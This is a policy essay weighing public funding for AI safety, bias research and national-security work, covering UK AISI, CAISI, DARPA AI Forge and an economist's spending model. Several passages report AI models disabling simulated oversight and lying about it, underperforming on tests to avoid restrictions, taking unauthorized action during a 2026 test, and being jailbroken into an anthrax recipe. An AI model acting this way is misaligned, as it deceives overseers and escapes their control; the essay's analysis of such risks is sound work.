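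Bengio, Hinton and colleagues begin their account of how people might lose control of AI with a familiar engineering problem. Developers train a model by rewarding behavior they can measure, which is never quite the behavior they want. A system with a slightly wrong goal does limited damage as long as people can correct it. A more capable one might work out that people would stop it, then hide what it was doing, acquire money, or copy itself to other servers as computer worms do. They also describe a slower route that does not require AI to resist correction. Companies and armies hand over more decisions to AI because human checking is expensive and their rivals have given it up, until nobody can take the decisions back.

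### Why public money, and why early

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government could resign, pay compensation and change the rules. That didn't give the families their lost years back, but the country could learn from what had happened. Nobody could recover and learn in this way after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but the first serious failure here might leave no chance to apply the lessons. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues conclude that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

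Preparing too early can also be harmful. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that acting on thin evidence can entrench measures that don't work. This risk is greater for regulation than for research, because a funder can let a failed program lapse more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

Companies will probably do too little of this work on their own, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a company has 8,000 owners and employees, about one in a million of the people alive. If it considers only their lives, it counts a millionth of the lives its safety research might save, while paying the full cost of the research. It may also lose customers to a rival that skips the extra testing. Lawsuits partly correct this for ordinary harms, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. But courts can't collect more than the company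 owns, and they may not survive a large enough disaster.

Much of this argument also applies to discrimination. A rejected job applicant bears the loss, and the software vendor usually doesn't. Market failure is therefore a reason for public funding of both agendas. Only the limit on what a lawsuit can recover is a reason to put catastrophic risk first.

A more distinctive argument is about timing. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues list problems they don't expect to go away as models grow, such as overseeing a system that produces false but convincing work, or keeping its behavior stable in situations it never met in training. Some of these may need breakthroughs, and they admit they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. They think AI could outperform people across many critical domains within this decade or the next. If a solution takes ten years, a government that waits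 for clear signs of danger before funding research will start too late.

This argument depends on whether research on today's models will still be useful for later ones. A measurement of how often one model deceives people goes out of date as quickly as a measurement of its bias. Methods probably last longer, such as ways of reading a model's activations or designing a test it can't recognize. That is a reason to fund methods, though a skeptic can fairly reply that nobody will know which ones carry over until the later systems exist.

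Advocates also point out that few others fund this research. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and a field that small probably has good projects that lack funding. It could also be small because researchers don't know how to make progress. And it is less neglected than it was in 2023, because the leading companies have safety teams and private donors support a good deal of university work.

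Safety research that doesn't depend on AI companies is still scarce. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and found that companies have internal models more capable than any that outsiders can study. A government is in a better position than a university to bargain for access to those models.

### The call for a third of research budgets

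Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to what those companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They did not derive the fraction from an estimate of the risk. Their list of eligible work includes reducing bias and incorporating the values of the many populations AI will affect, so a funder could meet the target partly with research that Gebru and Bender would welcome.

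No government or major company appears to have adopted the one-third target. The closest commitment came earlier, in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses this pledge alongside the one-third call. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, the same month the Science article came out, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still called for faster investment to keep up with commercial growth in capabilities.

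A target like this would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that real safety research can also make models more capable. A public funder has a similar problem, because applicants can relabel ordinary reliability work as safety research to qualify for the third of the budget reserved for it.

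### What an economist's calculation supports

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. He uses the method US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

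Now suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. US income per head is about $85,000 a year, so on this reasoning an average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the danger. That comes to 5% to 10% of income a year if spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive.

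This assumes that money can remove the whole risk, so the next step is to allow for how well the spending works. At the best level of spending, the last dollar that goes to prevention does as much good as the last dollar people spend on themselves. Jones writes this condition as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to prevention, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Ten million dollars is about 180 years of average American consumption. Jones takes a risk of 1% and, as a cautious guess, an η of 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so prevention should get about 1.8% of income.

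In practice η would change with the amount spent, because early projects usually achieve more than later ones. Jones's full model therefore has diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, x is spending, φ is the fraction of the risk that money could remove, and a sets how fast spending removes that fraction. In the main case, the danger arrives after ten years, δ₀ is 1%, half of that risk is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time changes the best level of spending a good deal.

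| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

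Only the last row includes any weight for future generations. Better research doesn't always justify a bigger budget, because when spending is very effective, a country can get most of the benefit with less money.

By Jones's approximation, a country should spend nothing when e × T × w is less than 1, where e is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and w is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of income. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, w falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. With everything else unchanged, the first dollar breaks even at a risk of about a third of 1%.

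The weakest input in Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of spending. Economists have decades of data behind the $10 million figure but none on how far a billion dollars of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe. One percent of US GDP is around $300 billion, more than 400 times what NSF spends on AI. No research field could absorb that, so spending on Jones's scale would have to pay for much besides research. His calculation is a good argument that governments spend too little on catastrophic risk if the risk is anywhere near 1%. But NSF can't use it to decide whether its next grant should go to work on deception or on hospital software, because that depends on what each grant would achieve.

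### Whether anyone can know the odds

Critics object that δ₀ is a guess. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Estimates that vary this much with wording probably weren't very firm. Researchers who are good at building AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on the world, and there is no record of past failures to check their estimates against.

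Jones partly answers this by testing a range of values. He ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and other inputs, including the effectiveness of spending, from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. That should reassure a funder who can't decide between a risk of 0.5% and one of 2%. It won't persuade a critic who thinks the range is invented, because drawing evenly from 0% to 2% already assumes an average risk of 1%. If the range were 0% to 0.1%, the best level of spending would usually be zero.

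Refusing to fund the work because the risk is low also relies on an estimate of that risk. On Jones's main assumptions, spending nothing is right only if the risk is below about 1 in 300. Someone may have good reasons to believe the risk is that low, but the claim that nobody can know the odds doesn't support that belief.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. People who disagree about the odds of catastrophe can still act on this approach, because they may agree on which abilities would worry them and can pay someone to check for those. This seems the best reply to the objection, and it justifies a steady budget for tests and for better testing methods, though nothing close to 8% of GDP.

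### What the checks have found

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for losing control of AI. AI systems would need the ability to defeat human oversight and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they had the chance. Experts disagree about all three. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

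Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, lost track of long jobs and failed at some of the steps needed to copy themselves to new servers, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. However, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, when agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the reassuring finding that they lack the abilities is the one most likely to be out of date.

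The evidence on models' tendencies comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers came close to asking for the behavior. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of such concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

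In July 2026, a model took unauthorized action against a real software project during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with some safety filters switched off. The action caused no harm, and in October AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed to it. The incident is better evidence than a simulation that a model may ignore limits while pursuing a task, though it is not evidence that the model was seeking power for any larger purpose.

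The best experiment on misuse so far had less alarming results than many people expected. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that worry in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without a teacher, through tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

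Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved analyzing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

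Because only nine people finished, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have done nothing for these beginners or more than doubled their chances. The trial is still evidence against inferring a large danger from models' scores on written biology tests. It did not cover trained biologists or any model released since the summer of 2025, so a funder who wanted to know about those would have to pay for another trial.

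### Would AI systems seek power?

Philosophers have challenged the reasoning behind concerns about loss of control as well as the evidence. Much of that reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, since money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

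The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on systems that pursue one goal and disregard almost everything else. Advocates give two main explanations of how developers might build such a system by accident. The first is that they may choose the wrong reward. For example, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The second is that a goal learned in training may lead to the wrong behavior in new surroundings. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

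Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a language model understands what people mean. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumors so it can run more trials. Thorstad gave this scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It refused, and explained that the point of curing cancer is to reduce suffering.

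That is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about ethics may not predict what it does during a long task. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave written reasoning that showed no bias, but they still favored some groups over others. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that no known example of a goal going wrong comes close to the scale the argument requires.

Some researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically, most of them building on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a toy case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves it a choice of three. If each outcome gets a random reward, the best one requires staying on three times out of four. In that sense, most possible goals favor keeping options open. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't establish the catastrophic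 claim either. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and avoiding an off switch falls far short of taking over the world.

His objections are a good reason to distrust anyone who calls catastrophe nearly certain. They do less to weaken the case for funding, which requires only a non-negligible risk. Two of the routes to disaster also don't involve power-seeking AI. People could use a model to make a weapon, or competition could push them into handing over control to AI.

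### From warnings to a federal institute

These worries reached US policy within months of the 2023 statement. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order also had a section on civil rights and discrimination, so agencies did not have to choose between the two agendas.

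Two days later in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute as governments gathered for the summit at Bletchley Park. *Affirmative safety* recounts that all 28 countries at the summit signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, and its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had spent years working on how to keep advanced AI under control. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program separately funded university researchers.

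In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute, a few percent of what a company spends on developing one leading model. The institute couldn't afford to build such models, so it needed companies to give it access to theirs. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to delay a release or to make other companies sign.

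The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. The testers measured what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They did not test whether either model would deceive the people operating it.

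## The case for limiting public work to national security

The officials who renamed the British and American safety institutes in 2025 wanted their governments' AI specialists to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and to leave most other harms to others. Peter Kyle, the Labour science secretary until September 2025, was the main advocate in Britain. His position differs from both agendas described so far because it includes fraud, which is a present harm, and the possibility that people lose control of AI, which is a catastrophic risk, but leaves out discrimination.

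### What a government can do that others cannot

Governments know things about weapons that other researchers don't. To judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would help a terrorist, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. UK AISI can ask the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, both of which Kyle (2025) named as partners in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

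Some of the institute's roughly 100 employees came from the intelligence agencies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In one exercise, four of its experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests but produced a step-by-step recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. A university team could probably have done that too, but would have found it harder to check whether the recipe would work.

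Governments also have duties that nobody else has. An employer who uses a discriminatory screening tool already has to answer to the courts, but no company is responsible for keeping nerve agents out of the London Underground. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, a spokesperson for Kyle's department said, "The first job of any government is keeping its citizens safe."

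These threats worry politicians of every party, so work on them tends to continue after the people who started it leave office. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created the British institute, and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it and kept it going. Starmer resigned on June 22, 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). His successor, Andy Burnham, has also kept the institute. In the United States, Biden's institute and Trump's center both tested models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biology.

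The last argument is that a small body works better when it takes on only a few tasks. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Computer Weekly reported that the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

An institute limited to national security can also work quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattack than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business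 leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). That month two ministers warned businesses in an open letter that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). An institute that also covered a dozen other subjects might not have had the right staff available that week.

But that speed depended on Anthropic's cooperation. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their leading models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A government has its own secrets and legal duties, but it has access to a company's model only as long as the company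 allows it.

### From taskforce to security institute

The British institute began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. That year his government set up a taskforce on the most advanced models under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the taskforce. In November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

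Sunak promised that the AI Safety Institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Its remit came to include crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk that systems become autonomous, and whether AI safety measures work.

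Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, and explained it ten days later in his letter to the committee. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

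The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that his department dealt with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organizations adopt AI responsibly. The challenge, a grant competition that opened in 2023, offered up to £400,000 for projects that tackle discrimination in AI systems. A single team could later win more than twice that amount from the institute for work on keeping AI under control.

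The government was inconsistent about whether the institute's work was changing. Kyle described a "renewed focus" but also said that the work "won't change". In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. The department's spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities".

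That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise. Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Sunak had given the institute work on social harms. The institute had also invited grant applications on these harms, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce bias. Hogarth may have been right about how most of the staff spent their time, but the institute had publicly taken on more than security. If bias was never a priority, dropping it can't have freed many people for other work, so the renaming did little to make the institute more focused.

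Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the scope of its own institute, and said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for the harms the government had promised to address. He thought neglecting those harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if government stopped asking what data went into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide that for everyone. He also denied that security and transparency compete, saying the public needs both before it will trust AI.

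### What happened to the research

The institute's publications give Hogarth some support. In October and November 2024, a few months before it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it announced a joint test of an Anthropic model, the release of dozens of evaluations for other researchers to use, and a bounty for new ways to test for dangerous capabilities. It also published an article on early lessons from testing advanced AI and the role of outside evaluators. None of these was mainly about discrimination. Two months of announcements is a small sample, but it suggests that the institute mostly tested what models could do.

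The institute continued some work on AI's effects on society under its new name. In 2025 it published a study that found chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and in May 2026 manipulation of human behavior was still one of its main subjects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports that the institute gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on what happens when AI becomes part of systems such as health care and energy grids. The word "security" was broad enough to cover a chatbot that changes how people vote, although Kyle's letter doesn't mention persuasion.

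Meyer suspected a bigger loss, writing on the day of the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, but Kyle contradicted it in his letter. He cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and wrote that the country could not afford to ignore them. Eight months later, in *AI Security Institute*, the government minister Lloyd (2025) again listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects.

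The grants are better evidence than the letters. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. It started with more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told DIGIT that highly capable systems with the wrong goals "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", much the same warning that Bengio and Hinton had been giving for two years.

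Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications for alignment research funding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in February 2026, about one in 13 of the applications. By then the fund, which is run by a British public body, had grown to £27 million, not all of it British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

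Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning as little tendency to pursue aims of its own, to reduce the risk of deception.
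- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. One of their questions is what a designer gains by making an AI system forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With the usual ones, researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let them steer training toward safer results.

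All three would have suited a funder with "safety" in its name, and none has much to do with fighting crime. Alignment researchers therefore did not lose their funding because of the new name, and a year later they had more of it. People who had believed Sunak's promise about bias had the most reason to feel let down.

The future of the alignment funding is less certain. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said a second round would open that summer. By August, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, it had closed applications and thought a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Total funding was still just over £27 million, for just over 60 projects.

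Ministers have gone back to using the word "safety". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now sits in Burnham's cabinet. In his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority". He was proud of having banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and of a social media ban for under-16s. He praised UK AISI for understanding powerful systems and how they behave. This is close to Kyle's division of labor, in which legislation handles social harms and a technical institute handles dangerous models.

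### The American mandate

Lutnick's June 2025 instructions to CAISI were broader than Kyle's letter in one respect, but narrower in that the tasks largely left out loss of control. The instructions did not specify where work on discrimination would go.

CAISI's tasks went beyond national security because Lutnick treated commercial strength as part of the job. The Commerce Department gave the center six tasks, half of which concern foreign rivals or foreign regulators. It compares American and adversary systems, tracks which countries adopt foreign AI, and looks for security holes and malign influence in adversaries' models. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help the United States dominate international standards. A British official could defend most of the testing as protection for the public, but lobbying against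 another country's rules is harder to defend on those grounds.

The rest of CAISI's mandate is close to UK AISI's. It signs voluntary agreements with companies, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and works with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It is also industry's main government contact for testing.

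### AI Forge

The work missing from Lutnick's list returned a year later in a military-sponsored program. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to work with CAISI and NSF, and to lead research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The agencies announced the resulting program on June 1, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026).

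DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's research agenda, justifies the spending as a response to market failure. The armed forces need AI that works when lives depend on it, often faster than a person can check it. They must also be able to certify it and connect it to old equipment. DARPA thinks companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. NSF, a civilian agency, gave a broader reason for joining. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, said in the agency's announcement that the program would serve national security "and, ultimately, all Americans".

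The agenda has 15 challenges, five in each of three areas.

| Research area | Aim | Examples of challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People understand what a system did and why | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision; trace failures that emerge only after many steps |
| Control | A system reliably does what people intend | Make models ask for help when unsure; contain agents that may not be trustworthy; design tests that predict behavior in use |
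| Adversarial robustness | A system keeps working under deliberate attack | Withstand poisoned training data; isolate hijacked agents in a group |

Researchers used to call much of this agenda AI safety. The first control challenge covers badly chosen rewards and goals that fail in new surroundings, the two problems Thorstad examined in the examples of the tomato plants and the keys. Another is to build secure containers for agents whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent". A third is to design tests that a model can't game by noticing it is being tested, with experts probing for "deception and goal drift". The agenda also includes judging scientific work that is beyond human experts, which is close to a problem Bengio and Hinton listed in 2023.

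DARPA mostly writes about reliability, control and assurance instead of safety, but the people who work on alignment recognized the subject. Many of them discuss their work on the forum LessWrong, where *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared the DARPA manager's letter and described the program as a crucial step. The post expressed hope that the program would bring "alignment research" into government and military use.

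The deception study described at the start of the first section would fit this agenda with little rewriting. The hiring study described alongside it doesn't fit any of the 15 challenges, although its methods might.

The military purpose affects the research questions as well as the vocabulary. One AI Forge challenge concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after deployment. An enemy could slowly corrupt such a system through the data it receives. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so researchers should find ways to secure it. A researcher worried about loss of control might first want to ask whether an army should use such a system at all, but AI Forge isn't funding work on that question.

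The awards will be large for university computer science but short. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, gives an expected range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year, with several awards annually. A year is enough to build a test or adapt a known method, but probably not to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for a decade. Only American universities, including military academies, can apply, and the lead researchers must be citizens or permanent residents. The Alignment Project, by contrast, funded teams in eight countries.

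GovSignals, which operates the program's website, lists tighter terms for the first round in *About AI Forge*. Each university could submit one proposal, on one challenge, with a budget of up to $1.5 million. Riverside Research, which administers the program, passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to pitch in person or online before it chooses.

Nearly 130 universities answered the June request. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first round had closed by late August. No projects were under way then, and DARPA had still not named any winners on the program's page in late October. So far, AI Forge is good evidence of what the administration is willing to support, but there are no results yet to show what the research can achieve.

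### Harms that a state doesn't count as threats

Critics' best argument comes from Kyle's list of crimes, which includes fraud but not discrimination. The size of the loss can't explain the difference, because a benefits office that wrongly demands repayment can do a household as much damage as a fraudster who empties a pensioner's account. The fraudster's use of AI counts as a security problem because he is a criminal, but the same damage falls outside the institute's focus when a lawful employer or government department causes it.

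Some of the worst known cases involve governments. Birtwistle pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Neither the Dutch tax authority nor Australia's welfare agency would have considered itself a threat to national security, but the Dutch authority scored foreign parents as higher risks, and the Australian agency, in the Robodebt scheme, used automated income estimates to unlawfully demand money from hundreds of thousands of people.

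Working closely with the security departments can also make it harder to investigate them. UK AISI's crime team partners with the Home Office, which runs the immigration system. In 2020, after campaigners took the Home Office to court, it scrapped a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, based partly on their nationality. Researchers who rely on the department for cases and data are poorly placed to look for similar tools.

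AI Forge has a related gap. DARPA considers a system controllable if it follows its operator's intent. A model that reliably treated foreign claimants as suspects would therefore count as controllable if officials had asked for that behavior.

Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. That is sensible for dangerous information such as an anthrax recipe, but Parliament has also had trouble reaching the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may have been an ordinary scheduling failure, but it is a bad sign for lawmakers' ability to supervise research the public can't see.

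Defenders reply that other bodies should handle these harms. Lloyd told Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that equality and data protection law already apply. This is a good but incomplete reply. An institute that works closely with the security agencies and the Home Office is an odd choice to investigate the state, and citizens would have reason to doubt its findings. In the Netherlands, for example, the data protection regulator fined the tax authority.

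But the regulator acted after the families had lost their money, and a division of labor works only if the other bodies have enough funding, technical staff and access to do their part. Britain partly meets these conditions. RAi UK, for example, funds research on AI in policing, and Kyle named the programs that were supposed to deal with bias. The division-of-labor argument is much weaker in the United States, where Lutnick named no other office and Trump has told agencies to give low priority to the discrimination cases that statistics support best.

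Supporters of the security approach can also argue that the realistic alternative is less research of every kind. Alignment researchers have benefited from this approach in Britain, through the Alignment Project, and may soon benefit in the United States, through AI Forge. Bias researchers may benefit indirectly. AI Forge teams are supposed to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so someone could take a better method for finding the cause of a model's decision and use it on a résumé screener, though another funder would have to pay for that work.

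## The case that both research agendas are political

Besides objecting to the order of priorities, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress think people have used the word "safety" to settle political questions inside technical work, including how to treat race and sex, what the public may read, and which companies may build advanced AI. The best-known critics are Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; Vice President Vance; Commerce Secretary Lutnick; and David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026.

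### Fairness and contested values

The critics can show mathematically that fairness standards depend on moral choices that no measurement can settle. Suppose a bank's software flags loan applicants who seem likely to default. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 200 would default, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the software catches half the people who would default, and half the people it flags would have defaulted. By those measures it treats the groups alike, but it wrongly flags 100 of the 800 applicants who would repay in group A (12.5%) and only 50 of the 900 in group B (5.6%).

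The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why the bank can't adjust this problem away. The rates obey the equation

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

where f is the share of reliable borrowers the software wrongly flags, p is the share of applicants who would default, v is the share of flagged applicants who would default, and c is the share of defaulters it catches. If p differs between two groups, f, v and c can't all match unless the software never flags a reliable borrower. Somebody has to decide which gap to accept. Conservatives ask why that should be a standards agency.

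Most of them also hold that fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, even if the results differ by group. US law has long gone further. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, it can treat a neutral-looking practice as discrimination if the practice hurts one group more and the employer can't justify it. Critics of the doctrine say it gives nervous companies a reason to adjust their decisions by race until the results look even across groups.

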